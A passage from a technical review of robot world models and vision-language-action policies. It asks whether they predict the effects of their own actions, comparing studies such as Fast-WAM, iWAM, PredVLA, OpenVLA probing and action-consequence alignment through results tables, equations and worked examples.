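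| V-JEPA 2-AC | one candidate movement | features of the next image | choosing the next movement |
| RoboJEPA | a candidate series of movements | features of later images | choosing the next movement |
| Cosmos Policy with planning | a candidate chunk | images, joint readings and value at the end of the chunk | choosing the next chunk |

DayDreamer uses its world model in perception, so it has the best claim to satisfy AE-2, provided that its encoder relies on the last action. Cosmos Policy has the weakest claim. It picks the most promising chunk of actions and cannot correct the movement until the chunk is over, which is planning in Butlin and colleagues' sense.

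V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA are harder to classify because they plan again after every movement. With a horizon of one step, V-JEPA 2-AC hardly looks ahead, and Assran and colleagues liken its reaching to *visual servoing*, an established way of controlling a robot by camera feedback. If consciousness depends only on computation, as Butlin and colleagues assume, a 16-second pause between movements doesn't rule out control, because a faster chip running the same program must get the same verdict.

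A better reason for doubt is that V-JEPA 2-AC waits until the arm has finished each movement before it plans another. The next image shows the full effects of the last command, so the model doesn't have to predict them. A robot that planned while still moving would have to predict where its unfinished command will take it, as VLASH does for the arm's position. That computation would be much closer to the one that forward models are thought to perform in human movement.

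V-JEPA 2-AC thus meets a literal reading of AE-2, but not the stricter standard in the fourth question, because it never checks its prediction for the chosen action against the image that follows. This check would be easy to add, since the predicted features ẑ and the real features z have the same format and training already computes the distance between them. If someone pushed the cup during a movement, that distance would probably be large in the part of the grid where the cup was. But at run time the planner discards ẑ and starts again from z, so the robot reaches for the cup's new position without detecting that something other than its own action moved the cup.

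## Whether prediction matters while the robot acts

V-JEPA 2-AC can't choose a movement without predicting its result, but a world action model (WAM) may not need its predictions after training. Learning to predict video can improve a policy's internal representation of the scene, and this benefit remains even if the network never predicts another frame. Alternatively, the robot may need the prediction while it acts. GR-1's gains from frame prediction must have come through training, because its action token couldn't use the predicted frame. In 2026 several groups compared matched policies that differed mainly in whether the actions could use a predicted future at run time.

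### Removing the future frames

Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, combined a pretrained video generator of 5 billion parameters with an action network of 1 billion, which outputs 32 actions at a time. During training the model processes tokens for the current frame, noisy tokens for future frames and noisy tokens for the actions. An attention mask controls which tokens can use information from which others:

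- Current-frame tokens use only each other.
- Future-frame tokens use each other and the current frame.
- Action tokens use each other and the current frame, but never the future frames.

Fast-WAM is trained with a flow-matching loss on both the video and the actions. When the robot acts, the model deletes the future-frame tokens. The attention mask prevents the actions from depending on those tokens, so deleting them leaves the actions unchanged, and Fast-WAM is a reactive policy at run time.

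Yuan and colleagues compared it with three variants on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms:

| Variant | Video loss in training | Future frames at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | yes | none | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | yes | denoised together with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | yes | generated first, then used to infer the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
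| No video training | no | none | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the video loss lowered the RoboTwin score by 8 points, while removing the future frames at run time did not lower it. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the variant without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, and the other three performed similarly to each other. Yuan and colleagues conclude that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns during training. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the video-first variant.

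On some tasks, Fast-WAM and the joint variant differed much more than their averages did. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in 90% of trials in uncluttered scenes and the joint variant in 52%, but the joint variant was better at hanging up a mug. Fast-WAM's lead on RoboTwin comes entirely from three tasks, and the joint variant did slightly better on average across the other 47. The variant without video training also started from the pretrained generator, so its lower score doesn't measure the effect of what the network had already learned from internet video.

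A simple equation explains why run-time prediction might make no difference. A policy that imagines a future and then acts on it has the action distribution

p(a | o, l) = Σ p(o' | o, l) × p(a | o, o', l)

where the sum runs over all possible futures o'. The imagined future comes from the current observation and the instruction, so it adds no information to them. Given enough demonstrations, a direct policy can learn the same distribution. Generating a future can help only where the demonstrations leave the right action unclear, because there the two designs may generalise differently.

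### Tests outside the training data

Yuan and colleagues' simulated tests were similar to the training data. Half of the RoboTwin trials used randomised scenes, as did 25,000 of the 27,500 training demonstrations.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (September 2026) repeated the comparison with harder tests in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*. Their models shared Fast-WAM's backbone and training settings and differed only in whether the action tokens could use the future-frame tokens. The tests changed the scenes, using LIBERO-Plus, reduced the demonstrations from 40 or 50 per task to 10, or withheld one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks at a time. In one version of the last test, the network could learn from videos of the withheld tasks, but without the robot's actions.

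Two other groups made similar comparisons. Li, Zheng and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus and RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 tabletop tasks, in *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026). Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained policies on the Droid recordings and tested them in surroundings that the recordings did not include, in *iWAM* (2026).

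| Test | Study | No future at run time | Predicted future at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | Zhou and colleagues | 96.85% | 97.75% |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | Zhou and colleagues | 88.50% | 96.95% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Zhou and colleagues | 53.75% | 67.72% |
| Withheld tasks, no video | Zhou and colleagues | 2.10% | 6.25% |
| Withheld tasks, video without actions | Zhou and colleagues | 5.90% | 69.90% |
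| RoboCasa, 1,000 demonstrations per task | Li and colleagues | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | Li and colleagues | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Li and colleagues | 60.0% | 70.4% |
| Droid, new simulated scenes | Kapoor and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| Droid, real robot | Kapoor and colleagues | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In both studies, the two designs perform almost equally under familiar conditions. The studies reached different conclusions because Yuan and colleagues tested few other conditions. The gap between the designs grows when demonstrations are scarce or the scene changes, as one would expect from the equation. In one of the real Droid tasks, Fast-WAM placed at least one block in a bowl in 80% of trials but never placed all three, while the policy with a generated future placed all three in 85%.

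A policy can also generalise without generating future frames. π0.5 generates none, yet it scored 65% in the simulated Droid tests. In Zhou and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus tests it scored 84.4%, higher than any WAM they tried. π0.5 was pretrained on far more robot data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design, but it suggests that Fast-WAM's 9.2% reflects its particular design and training.

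The most revealing result is for withheld tasks with video. The action network had learned from other tasks how to turn an expected movement into commands, and the video network learned from the new videos which movement to expect. UniPi combines passive video prediction and inverse dynamics in the same way. In Fast-WAM, the action tokens cannot use the tokens that carry the expected movement. The videos of withheld tasks contained no commands, so neither network could have learned from them what a command does.

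### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how clear the predicted future has to be. Their model normally denoises video and actions together over ten steps. For this test, they ran the video network for only the first few steps and reused its last features for the remaining action steps, without any retraining.

On one group of LIBERO tasks, with a single video pass, the policy beat Fast-WAM by 26 points in altered scenes and by 90 points on withheld tasks with video. The other nine passes never added more than 1.8 points, and they lowered the success rate in altered scenes.

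During that single pass, the future-frame tokens are random numbers, so it's unclear whether the network predicts a future at all. A short proof by Kapoor and colleagues helps to answer this. Let z be the noise, o' the real future and c the current observation and instruction. Flow matching trains the video network to output the velocity z − o'. The noise contains no information about the future, so the best possible output is z minus the average future:

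v(z, c) = z − E[o' | c]

Subtracting this velocity from the noise gives

z − v(z, c) = E[o' | c]

The result is the same for every z. An ideal network therefore predicts, in one pass, the average of all the futures to which it assigns some probability. Where demonstrators act differently from one another, this average is blurred, much like GR-1's predicted frame. The action network uses the video network's internal features instead, which could contain more or less detail than this output.

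When Zhou and colleagues trained versions with learned placeholders or zeros in place of the noise, success on withheld tasks fell from 97% to about 10%, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having extra tokens to compute with. They attribute the drop to pretraining, in which the generator had always started from noisy frames. The actions seem to depend on what the generator computes as it begins to produce a video.

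The features that provided nearly all of the benefit were computed at the first step, when the draft actions were also pure noise. The network had not yet chosen an action, so these features can't describe that action's effects.

Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM on this finding. It always runs the video network once, on pure noise, and half of its training examples also use pure noise. It reached 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the version that denoises the video and 62 for Fast-WAM. LAWA, a model by Li and colleagues, also avoids generating frames at run time. It predicts the actions together with a compact code for the motion between frames, and it scored 74.4% on LIBERO-Plus.

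### When the average future is too vague

An average future is most useful when the possible futures are similar. Kapoor and colleagues trained a policy on features from a single pass over random noise. On LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, this policy did as well as one given a fully generated future, but it succeeded in fewer than 3% of simulated Droid trials. Droid's recordings vary much more than LIBERO's. When the video model generated futures from random noise, their average squared pixel error against the real recordings was over ten times as large for Droid as for LIBERO.

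Kapoor and colleagues identify two problems. A single pass doesn't settle on one future, and in training the randomly chosen noise may correspond to a different future from the one the demonstrator's actions produced. Their model, iWAM, addresses both by learning to jump directly between a future and the noise that would generate it, in either direction. Training the action network then takes three steps:

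1. The video network converts the recorded future into its matching noise.
2. It makes one pass from this noise back towards the future.
3. The action network learns to output the demonstrator's actions from the internal features of that pass.

At run time, iWAM draws random noise and needs only one video pass. Suppose the cup's image can shift by 20 or 40 pixels with equal probability, and the noise is a single number equally likely to be positive or negative. The full flow would map negative noise to a shift of 20 pixels and positive noise to a shift of 40. An ordinary first step points to the average of 30 pixels in both cases, but iWAM's jump can point to 20 or 40.

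iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of simulated Droid trials, close to the 96.7% achieved with a generated video. On the real robot, a faster version scored 85%, compared with 80% for the policy that generated a video. In iWAM the noise selects a future and the actions follow from it, which is the reverse of a forward model.

### Adding prediction to a VLA

These comparisons all began with a video generator. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues started from a vision-language network instead and compared four ways of adding prediction. *Implicit future alignment* uses prediction only as an auxiliary training loss. *Future queries* are extra tokens that learn to summarise the future, and the policy can use them to choose actions at run time. A *future expert* is a parallel network whose internal features guide the actions. An *external predictor* gives the policy a finished prediction of future image features.

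| Method | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, familiar scenes | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | DOMINO, moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 71.8% | 52.3% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| Implicit future alignment | 74.1% | 62.3% | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Future queries | 72.9% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 13.5% |
| Future expert | 76.2% | 62.6% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| External predictor | 74.7% | 60.7% | 11.8% | 15.1% |

The auxiliary loss alone provided most of the gain in RoboTwin's familiar scenes, in line with Yuan and colleagues' results. Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Ma and colleagues trained only on clean RoboTwin scenes, which helps explain their low scores in randomised ones, but the auxiliary loss still did best there. The two methods with a separate prediction network were clearly better only on DOMINO, where objects move across the table. The robot doesn't cause that motion, so predicting it is useful even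 for a policy with no model of its own actions' effects. On a real robot, the future expert did best overall, with 73.8% success compared with 45.0% without prediction.

The future expert also makes the network larger. To separate the effect of size from that of prediction, Ma and colleagues trained the same enlarged network without a prediction loss, and it scored 73.6% on LIBERO-Plus. When they trained the expert to reproduce features of the current image, the network scored 74.0%, which is 2.2 points below the full method. About half of the total gain of 4.4 points therefore came from predicting the future instead of the present. Three training runs of the full method ranged from 75.5% to 77.4%, so the 2.2-point difference is suggestive but not large.

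Prediction can also make a policy worse. Adding implicit future alignment to π0.5 lowered its success rate in familiar RoboTwin scenes from 69.1% to 63.6%, while the external predictor raised it to 71.7%. Ma and colleagues suspect that the auxiliary loss distorted features that π0.5 had learned in pretraining.

### Why these benefits don't show a forward model

These experiments all vary whether the actions can use a predicted future, but in nearly all of them the prediction does not depend on a chosen action. In Zhou and colleagues' equations, the video network receives no actions. Ma and colleagues' future expert passes information to the action tokens but receives none from them. They define world modelling as anticipating what happens along demonstrated trajectories.

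A policy could gain everything that a predicted future provided in these studies by perfectly predicting what a demonstrator's camera would show next and inferring the matching commands, even if it could not predict what a different command would do. The results therefore bear on AE-2's third question, whether the system uses a prediction at run time, but leave open the first, whether the prediction depends on the system's own action.

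Yuan and colleagues' joint variant is a partial exception. Information can pass between its video and action tokens, so its predicted frames could depend on the draft actions. However, Zhou and colleagues' single-pass result suggests that such a policy gains little from this dependence.

A negative result would be equally inconclusive, because Fast-WAM might have learned a good deal about the effects of its actions and might use what it learned without any future-frame tokens. A better test would keep the predicted future in both policies and change only whether that prediction depends on the candidate action. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of AD-WM with V-JEPA 2-AC came closer to this by varying how well the predictions distinguished between candidate actions.

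### PredVLA

*PredVLA* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) uses prediction in a way that fits AE-2 much better. Its policy follows *predictive coding*, a theory of the brain in which a network constantly predicts its sensory input and changes its internal state to reduce the errors. Camera images and joint readings affect the state of PredVLA's recurrent network only through the difference between what it predicted and what the robot sensed.

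The network has four modules, one for the task, one for vision and two for action. Each carries a state h from one step to the next:

h(t) = (1 − 1/τ) h(t−1) + (1/τ) tanh(inputs + U c(t))

The time constant τ is 16 steps for the task module and 2 for the lowest action module, so the task state changes more slowly than the movement state. The matrix U is fixed after training, and c is a set of adjustable numbers. The network computes default values c₀ for these numbers at each step. It predicts compressed image features v̂, joint and gripper readings q̂, and the next action from the resulting states.

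At every control step, PredVLA does the following:

1. It adds the latest observation to a record of the last 40 steps.
2. It measures how badly its predictions fit this record.
3. It adjusts c to improve the fit, recalculates its states over the whole record, and repeats this ten times. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. It outputs an action from the revised state.

The quantity it reduces is

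E = Σ [ ‖v − v̂‖² / 192 + ‖q − q̂‖² / 9 + ½ ‖c − c₀‖² ]

where the sum covers the 40 steps, v has 192 numbers and q has 9. The last term keeps c close to its default value, so a single odd reading can't change the state completely.

As a simplified example, suppose PredVLA predicts that the hand has moved 10 cm, the sensors measure 8 cm, and c is added directly to the prediction. PredVLA then chooses c to minimise (8 − 10 − c)² + ½c². This gives c = −1.33, so the revised estimate is about 8.7 cm. The Kalman-style formula gives the same answer with K = 2/3.

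PredVLA also feeds the previous action and the predicted joint readings into its vision module, so the predicted image can depend on what the robot has just done. Sawada and Kasahara call this pathway an efference copy.

The system has only 676,000 trainable parameters, plus frozen networks that encode the images and the instruction, and it runs about 22 times a second. It succeeded in 86.9% of trials on LIBERO's three groups of short tasks, and in 75.4% across all four groups, which include the long tasks. Behaviour-cloning policies of the same size, with the same encoders and demonstrations, scored 19.7% (a transformer) and 10.3% (an LSTM, a common recurrent network) across all four groups.

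To find out which parts mattered, Sawada and Kasahara changed PredVLA into the LSTM policy one step at a time. Each row below keeps the changes above it, except that the last is the separately trained LSTM policy:

| Change | Success on short tasks |
|---|---|
| Full PredVLA | 86.1% |
| No correction from prediction errors at run time | 77.3% |
| No adjustable c in training either | 63.9% |
| No sensory prediction, observations enter the network directly | 11.6% |
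| All modules change at the same speed | 10.3% |
| LSTM in place of the original recurrent network | 14.5% |
| Original LSTM policy | 11.7% |

The drop from 63.9% to 11.6%, which Sawada and Kasahara emphasise, accounts for about 70% of the total difference but is weaker evidence for prediction than it appears. The version that scored 63.9% receives no observations while it acts, because the first change removed the correction through which sensory input reached its state, whereas the version that scored 11.6% does receive them. The drop may therefore have more to do with how badly very small imitation policies use their observations than with the value of prediction. Giving the 63.9% version direct access to image features also lowered its success rate, to 48.6%.

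The first change bears most directly on AE-2, because it leaves the trained network unchanged and stops only the comparison between predicted and actual sensation. This lowers success by 8.8 points. The comparison clearly helps, but the robot still completes 77% of the tasks without sensing anything, so these tasks need little feedback. In a separate test, giving every module the same time constant lowered success by 17 to 29 points, depending on the group of tasks.

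PredVLA's design comes closer to AE-2 than those of the other systems covered so far. It predicts sensory input, can take its own last action into account, and updates its state during the movement based on the mismatch between predicted and actual input. DayDreamer's encoder never explicitly computes such a mismatch.

The main doubt is whether PredVLA's visual predictions depend on the copied action. PredVLA learned from demonstrations, and the state that produces the copied action may already determine the next image, so the vision module could learn to ignore the copy. The copy is also the network's reconstruction of what it did, which can change when PredVLA revises the last 40 steps. If someone pushes the cup and its image shifts 20 pixels instead of 40, the network could reduce its visual error by revising the arm's reconstructed movement from 2 cm to 1 cm. The joint readings would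 count against that revision, because they would still show that the arm had moved 2 cm.

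## Reading predictions from a policy's internal activity

PredVLA outputs its predictions, so anyone can compare them with what the robot senses. OpenVLA and most other VLAs output only actions, so any prediction they make about the effects of those actions exists only in their internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers look for such hidden quantities with probes, such as the one that read the gripper's displacement from PreWAM's tokens.

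### How probing works

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activity x of one layer, and note the true value y of some quantity for each input. They fit a simple model to part of these data, usually a linear one, ŷ = w·x + b, and test it on the rest. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of ŷ) / (variance of y)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

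One weakness of the method is that the probe may compute the prediction itself. Suppose a layer encodes the movement the policy is about to make and nothing else about the future. If each centimetre of movement shifts the cup's image by 20 pixels, a linear probe trained to predict the shift will learn to multiply the movement by 20. It will score 1 even though the network never computed the shift.

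The other weakness of probes is that they can read information the network doesn't use. Much of a network's input survives into later layers whether or not it affects the output, so testing whether the network uses the information requires changing the activity and checking whether the output changes.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines three claims of increasing strength. A quantity is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from the network's internal activity on inputs similar to the probe's training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe stays accurate when someone changes the inputs that the quantity depends on. It is *steerable* if editing the activity to change the probe's reading makes the network act as if the new value were true. A forward model's predictions should be strongly decodable when the action changes,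 and also steerable if the policy uses them.

### Probing OpenVLA

Molinari and colleagues recorded OpenVLA's activity at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 over 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each of the four groups of tasks, with 66,931 steps in total. They averaged each layer's activity over the patches into which the network divides an image. Their probes had to predict the change in the image embedding e, the averaged code for the image that enters the network:

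Δe = e(t+K) − e(t)

where K was 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They chose the change because successive embeddings are so similar that a probe could predict the next one well by copying the present. For each layer, horizon and group of tasks, they trained linear probes and small nonlinear networks. The best test scores were:

| LIBERO tasks | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
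| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The nonlinear probes never did significantly better than the linear ones. Scores were highest in the middle layers and lower near the output.

Molinari and colleagues also trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding alone, to test whether they could predict as well without OpenVLA's activity. Probes given that activity did better at every horizon in every group. In an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, however, probes trained on the embedding alone sometimes did better. The researchers conclude that OpenVLA contains an implicit world model that develops during training.

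The baseline is weaker than it seems because averaging the raw patches may discard much of the information about where objects are, while later layers can encode an object's position in a form that survives averaging. OpenVLA's activity could therefore outperform the embedding just by representing the current scene better. The best probes at 10 and 30 steps received both the embedding and the activity, so their scores do not measure what the activity alone contains.

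### Intended movements and task progress

A larger problem is that the probes never had to distinguish between actions. Molinari and colleagues describe the robot and its surroundings with the equation e(t+1) = F(e(t)), which holds for one fixed policy. F has no input for an action, so it corresponds to passive prediction. Every moment in their data has only one continuation, because nobody returned the robot to an earlier state and tried a different action. A probe can therefore score well by combining the present scene with what a competent robot usually does next.

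The higher scores at longer horizons fit this explanation. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so the change over 30 steps depends on 29 actions that it has not yet chosen. Molinari and colleagues plausibly attribute the low scores at one step to noise in the embeddings, but their best scores are still for changes that depend little on the next action.

Like the probe that multiplies by 20, the probes may have read the movement that OpenVLA was about to make. They may also have read how far the task had progressed. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on π0.5's activity that predicted the fraction of the task remaining with an R² of 0.95. When they named a different object in the instruction but kept the image, the probe's output hardly changed, so the information about progress probably came from the image. Progress predicts a good deal about the future, because the arm usually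 moves down towards an object early in a pick-and-place task and lifts and carries it later.

Molinari and colleagues describe OpenVLA as a product of policy-based reinforcement learning, because they count behaviour cloning as a special case of it. This description can mislead, since OpenVLA never learned from the results of its own actions. The versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO showed a smaller advantage over the embedding baseline than the general model did. If the decoded information helped the policy perform the LIBERO tasks, fine-tuning would probably have increased that advantage.

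The study did not test whether OpenVLA uses the information. Averaging over patches made interventions impractical, as Molinari and colleagues acknowledge.

### Trying other actions from the same state

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did vary the action. They studied OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at once, on a simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 moments they restored the simulator to the same state and executed 32 different action chunks, the policy's own and 31 smooth variations of it. They then trained probes on the network's last layer to predict how far each mug would move along each axis:

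| What the probe receives | R² for the mugs' movement |
|---|---|
| Activity only | 0.66–0.91 |
| Activity and chunk, where a chunk has the same effect in every state | 0.80–0.95 |
| Activity and chunk, where a chunk's effect depends on the state | 0.90–0.98 |

The first row supports the doubts about the earlier study. A probe that cannot distinguish between the 32 chunks still explains most of the variation, because those chunks resemble the policy's own chunk, which the activity fully determines.

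Jeong and colleagues conclude from the last row that the activity encodes what an action will do to the objects. But they recorded the activity once for each state and gave the alternative chunks only to the probe, so OpenVLA-OFT cannot have computed a separate prediction for each chunk.

The probe could succeed even if the policy doesn't predict the effects of its actions. Let h be 1 if the gripper holds a mug and 0 if it doesn't, and let u be the gripper's movement in centimetres. The mug then moves by h × u. A probe that multiplies activity by action can predict this movement perfectly even if the network represents only h, which is useful for predicting where the mug will go but is not itself a prediction. Jeong and colleagues also did not train the same probe on raw image features, so their results don't show how much the policy's own processing contributed.

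They then edited the last layer's activity and let the policy's action head, the small network that turns this activity into a chunk, compute a new chunk. Changing the activity only along the direction that the probe reads raised the white mug by a median of 2.1 mm over the range of edits. Choosing a direction that also accounted for the action head's response raised it by 12.9 mm, as much as the best direction they found with the simulator. This second edit works because it usefully changes the commanded movement. They could have found the same direction using an accurate model of the mugs that was separate from the policy, so the edit's success doesn't show that the policy uses a prediction. The weak effect of the first edit suggests that the policy doesn't use one, but little computation remains after the last layer for it to do so.

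### Encoded but unused information

In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues show how completely a policy can ignore information that a probe reads easily. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. Each LIBERO scene in the test contained several objects and normally came with an instruction to pick up a particular one. They kept the scene but changed the instruction to name a different object that was also visible and within reach.

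The robot went for the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the policy, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the old target 80.8% of the time and GR00T 94.2%. Yet linear probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly from the VLAs' activity at the instruction tokens.

The policies responded to language to some extent. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success rate on LIBERO's goal tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. Naming another object in the scene also changed the policies' intermediate estimates of the action, but the change was rarely large enough to redirect the robot.

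The probes' task was easy, since they read an object's name from the tokens that contained it. They scored nearly perfectly, but the activity they read gave very little control over the robot's choice. Similarly, a policy's activity might contain an accurate prediction that a grasp will miss, and the policy might still close the gripper because demonstrators did so in similar scenes. Jiang and colleagues did not probe for predicted consequences, but their result shows that finding one would not establish that the policy uses it to choose actions.

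Steering also failed for task progress. Bhardwaj and colleagues edited the activity in the first layer of π0.5's language network to indicate a stage 20% further into the task. Probes on the later layers still decoded the original stage, and the actions did not become more like those of the later stage. The network may not use progress, or it may recompute it from activity that the edit did not change.

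A robot's behavior is much easier to change by editing activity that represents movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identifies directions in a model's activity that correspond to the speed and direction of motion and affect the choice of action. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's activity during one task and inserted it while the robot faced another scene. The robot followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. This is not surprising, because they replaced activity in late layers of the action expert, where the network has nearly finished computing the movement. A test for predicted consequences must therefore avoid changing the planned movement directly.

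### A decisive experiment

A better experiment would have four steps:

1. Hold the image fixed and change the action that the network itself processes. In OpenVLA, one could replace the first action token, which sets the movement along one axis, and record the activity at the tokens that follow. In π0, one could supply different draft chunks. A simulator restored to the same state would show each action's true effect.
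2. Train a linear probe to decode the effect from this activity, and test it on new scenes and on actions that demonstrators would not have chosen.
3. Train the same kind of probe on only the image features and the action.
4. Alter the decoded effect without altering the network's representation of the action, and see whether the rest of the movement changes.

The score in the second step should measure how well the decoded effects distinguish between actions. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, propose a suitable error measure:

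error = ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the true difference between the effects of two actions from the same state, and Δ̂ is the predicted difference. Moving the wrist camera 2 cm instead of 1 cm shifts the cup's image by 40 pixels instead of 20, so Δ is 20. A passive predictor predicts the same shift for both movements, so Δ̂ is 0 and the error is 1. A probe that decodes shifts of 38 and 22 pixels has a Δ̂ of 16 and an error of 0.2.

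Two predictors can be about equally accurate at predicting states but differ in how well they predict the effects of altered actions. Gaggar and colleagues trained one predictor on expert behaviour and another on the same amount of expert behaviour with random noise added to the actions. Both predicted states about equally well, but the one trained with noise was better at predicting the effects of altered actions, by about 16% in a pushing task and 48% in a peg-insertion task.

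The comparison in the third step needs simple probes. A network computes its activity from the image, the instruction and the action, so the activity can't contain more information about the effect than those inputs do. A powerful enough probe could calculate the effect from the inputs by itself. A simple probe can show how much of that calculation the network has already done.

In the mug example, suppose the gripper holds the mug half the time and moves 1 cm left or right with equal probability. A linear probe that receives h and u can only compute a weighted sum of them. Its best prediction of the mug's movement is u/2, with an R² of 0.5. If a linear probe on the network's activity scores close to 1, the network must have combined the movement with the state of the grip. The multiplying probe that Jeong and colleagues used would score 1 on either input, so its score could not show whether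 the network had combined them.

Another method is to subtract the baseline's prediction and train the probe to decode only what remains. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, did this for Octo, a policy that receives the previous image as well as the current one. A probe could decode the previous scene from the activity of Octo's smaller version with an R² of 0.39, but the R² was only 0.02 for the part that the current image did not predict. Without the subtraction, the score of 0.39 would have looked like evidence of memory.

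The last step tests whether the policy uses the decoded prediction to choose its actions. Suppose the policy drafts a 2 cm movement to shift the cup's image 40 pixels, and the experimenter edits the decoded prediction for that draft to 60 pixels. If the policy uses the prediction to correct its draft, it should shorten the movement to about 1.3 cm. If it represents the prediction without using it, it should still move 2 cm. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control.

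When Jeong and colleagues edited the policy's internal activity so that a probe decoded a greater current height for a mug, the policy's next movements left the mug about 2 mm lower. They suggest that the policy may have been compensating for the mug's apparent height, but they did not test this. Even if it was, it would have been responding to the mug's perceived current position, not to a predicted effect of its own actions.

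Experimenters would also need to measure the movement, not just how much the activity changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that words about direction strongly affected GR00T N1.7's actions but barely changed its internal representations. A fast approximation of the effects of edits worked well for GR00T but not for π0.5, so experimenters would need to carry out the edits rather than estimate their effects.

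None of these studies combined all four steps. If OpenVLA passed them, it would satisfy the first three of AE-2's four questions, because it would predict the sensory effects of particular actions and use those predictions while choosing a movement. It still could not compare a prediction with the next image, because it has no memory of earlier timesteps. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the prediction might be in a layer that nobody probed or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

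## Changing the action or its effect

Experiments that break the usual link between an action and its effect measure what a system outputs, so they don't depend on probing the right layer. Experimenters can give a predictive model a different action for the same image. They can also keep the commands the same but change what they do, or move an object while the robot is moving.

In the cup example, the cup's image normally shifts 40 pixels to the left when the wrist camera moves 2 cm to the right.

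| Test | Forward model | Passive video predictor | Reactive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 1 cm instead of 2 cm for the same image | predicts 20 pixels instead of 40 | predicts the same frame, because it has no input for the action | can't take the test, because it outputs actions |
| Mirror the camera image | is wrong by 80 pixels, which reveals that commands have new effects | is also wrong, but would be wrong after any unusual movement | steers away from the cup |
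| Push the cup during the movement | leaves 20 pixels that the command doesn't explain | can't distinguish the push from an unusual movement | reaches for the new position, whatever moved the cup |

In the last two rows, a forward model helps only if the system compares its prediction with the next image. To adapt to the mirrored view, the system must also be able to learn.

### False actions with lower errors

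Touch that people cause themselves feels more ticklish when a machine delays it or changes its direction, so that it no longer matches their movement. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, ran a comparable test on two small world models, LeWM and SMWM. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, these predict the features of the next image from the current features z and an action. Wang and colleagues kept z and the recorded next features z' fixed, changed the action, and measured the error

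E(a) = ‖P(z, a) − z'‖²

where P is the predictor. If the next features are predictable and the model has learned exactly what actions do, no false action can have a lower error than the real one. To look for a false action that does, they took one step from the real action a in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

â = a − ρ g / ‖g‖

Here g is the gradient of E at a, and ρ sets the size of the step.

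Wang and colleagues tried this on 10,000 recorded steps in each of four simulated tasks. As ρ rose from 0.05 to 0.25, the false action generally had the lower error less often, but this remained common even at 0.25 in several combinations of model and task. When they carried out such actions in the simulator, the results differed on average from the recorded ones, and the difference grew with ρ.

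Suppose a model has learned that each centimetre of camera movement shifts the cup's image by 18 pixels, but the true figure is 20. For a recorded movement of 2 cm, it predicts a shift of 36 pixels instead of 40. Given a false movement of 2.2 cm, it predicts 39.6, which is closer to the recorded shift. A planner using this model to produce a 40-pixel shift would choose about 2.2 cm and overshoot by about 4 pixels.

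Any slightly inaccurate model whose predictions depend on the action will have this fault for small enough steps, and so fail the test. A passive predictor, which ignores actions, would pass because its error is the same for every action, so no false action can give a lower error than the real one.

The proposed correction, Action-Consequence Alignment, adds a penalty to training whenever the false actions in a batch have a lower average error than the real ones:

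L = max(0, average of [E(a) − E(â)])

This raised the success rate of planning in every task:

| Task | LeWM | LeWM, corrected | SMWM | SMWM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get to another room, strict scoring | 73.8% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 95.8% |
| Position a two-jointed arm | 67.0% | 72.0% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 81.0% | 83.2% | 81.4% | 84.4% |
| Move a cube, strict scoring | 30.8% | 34.0% | 66.2% | 72.4% |

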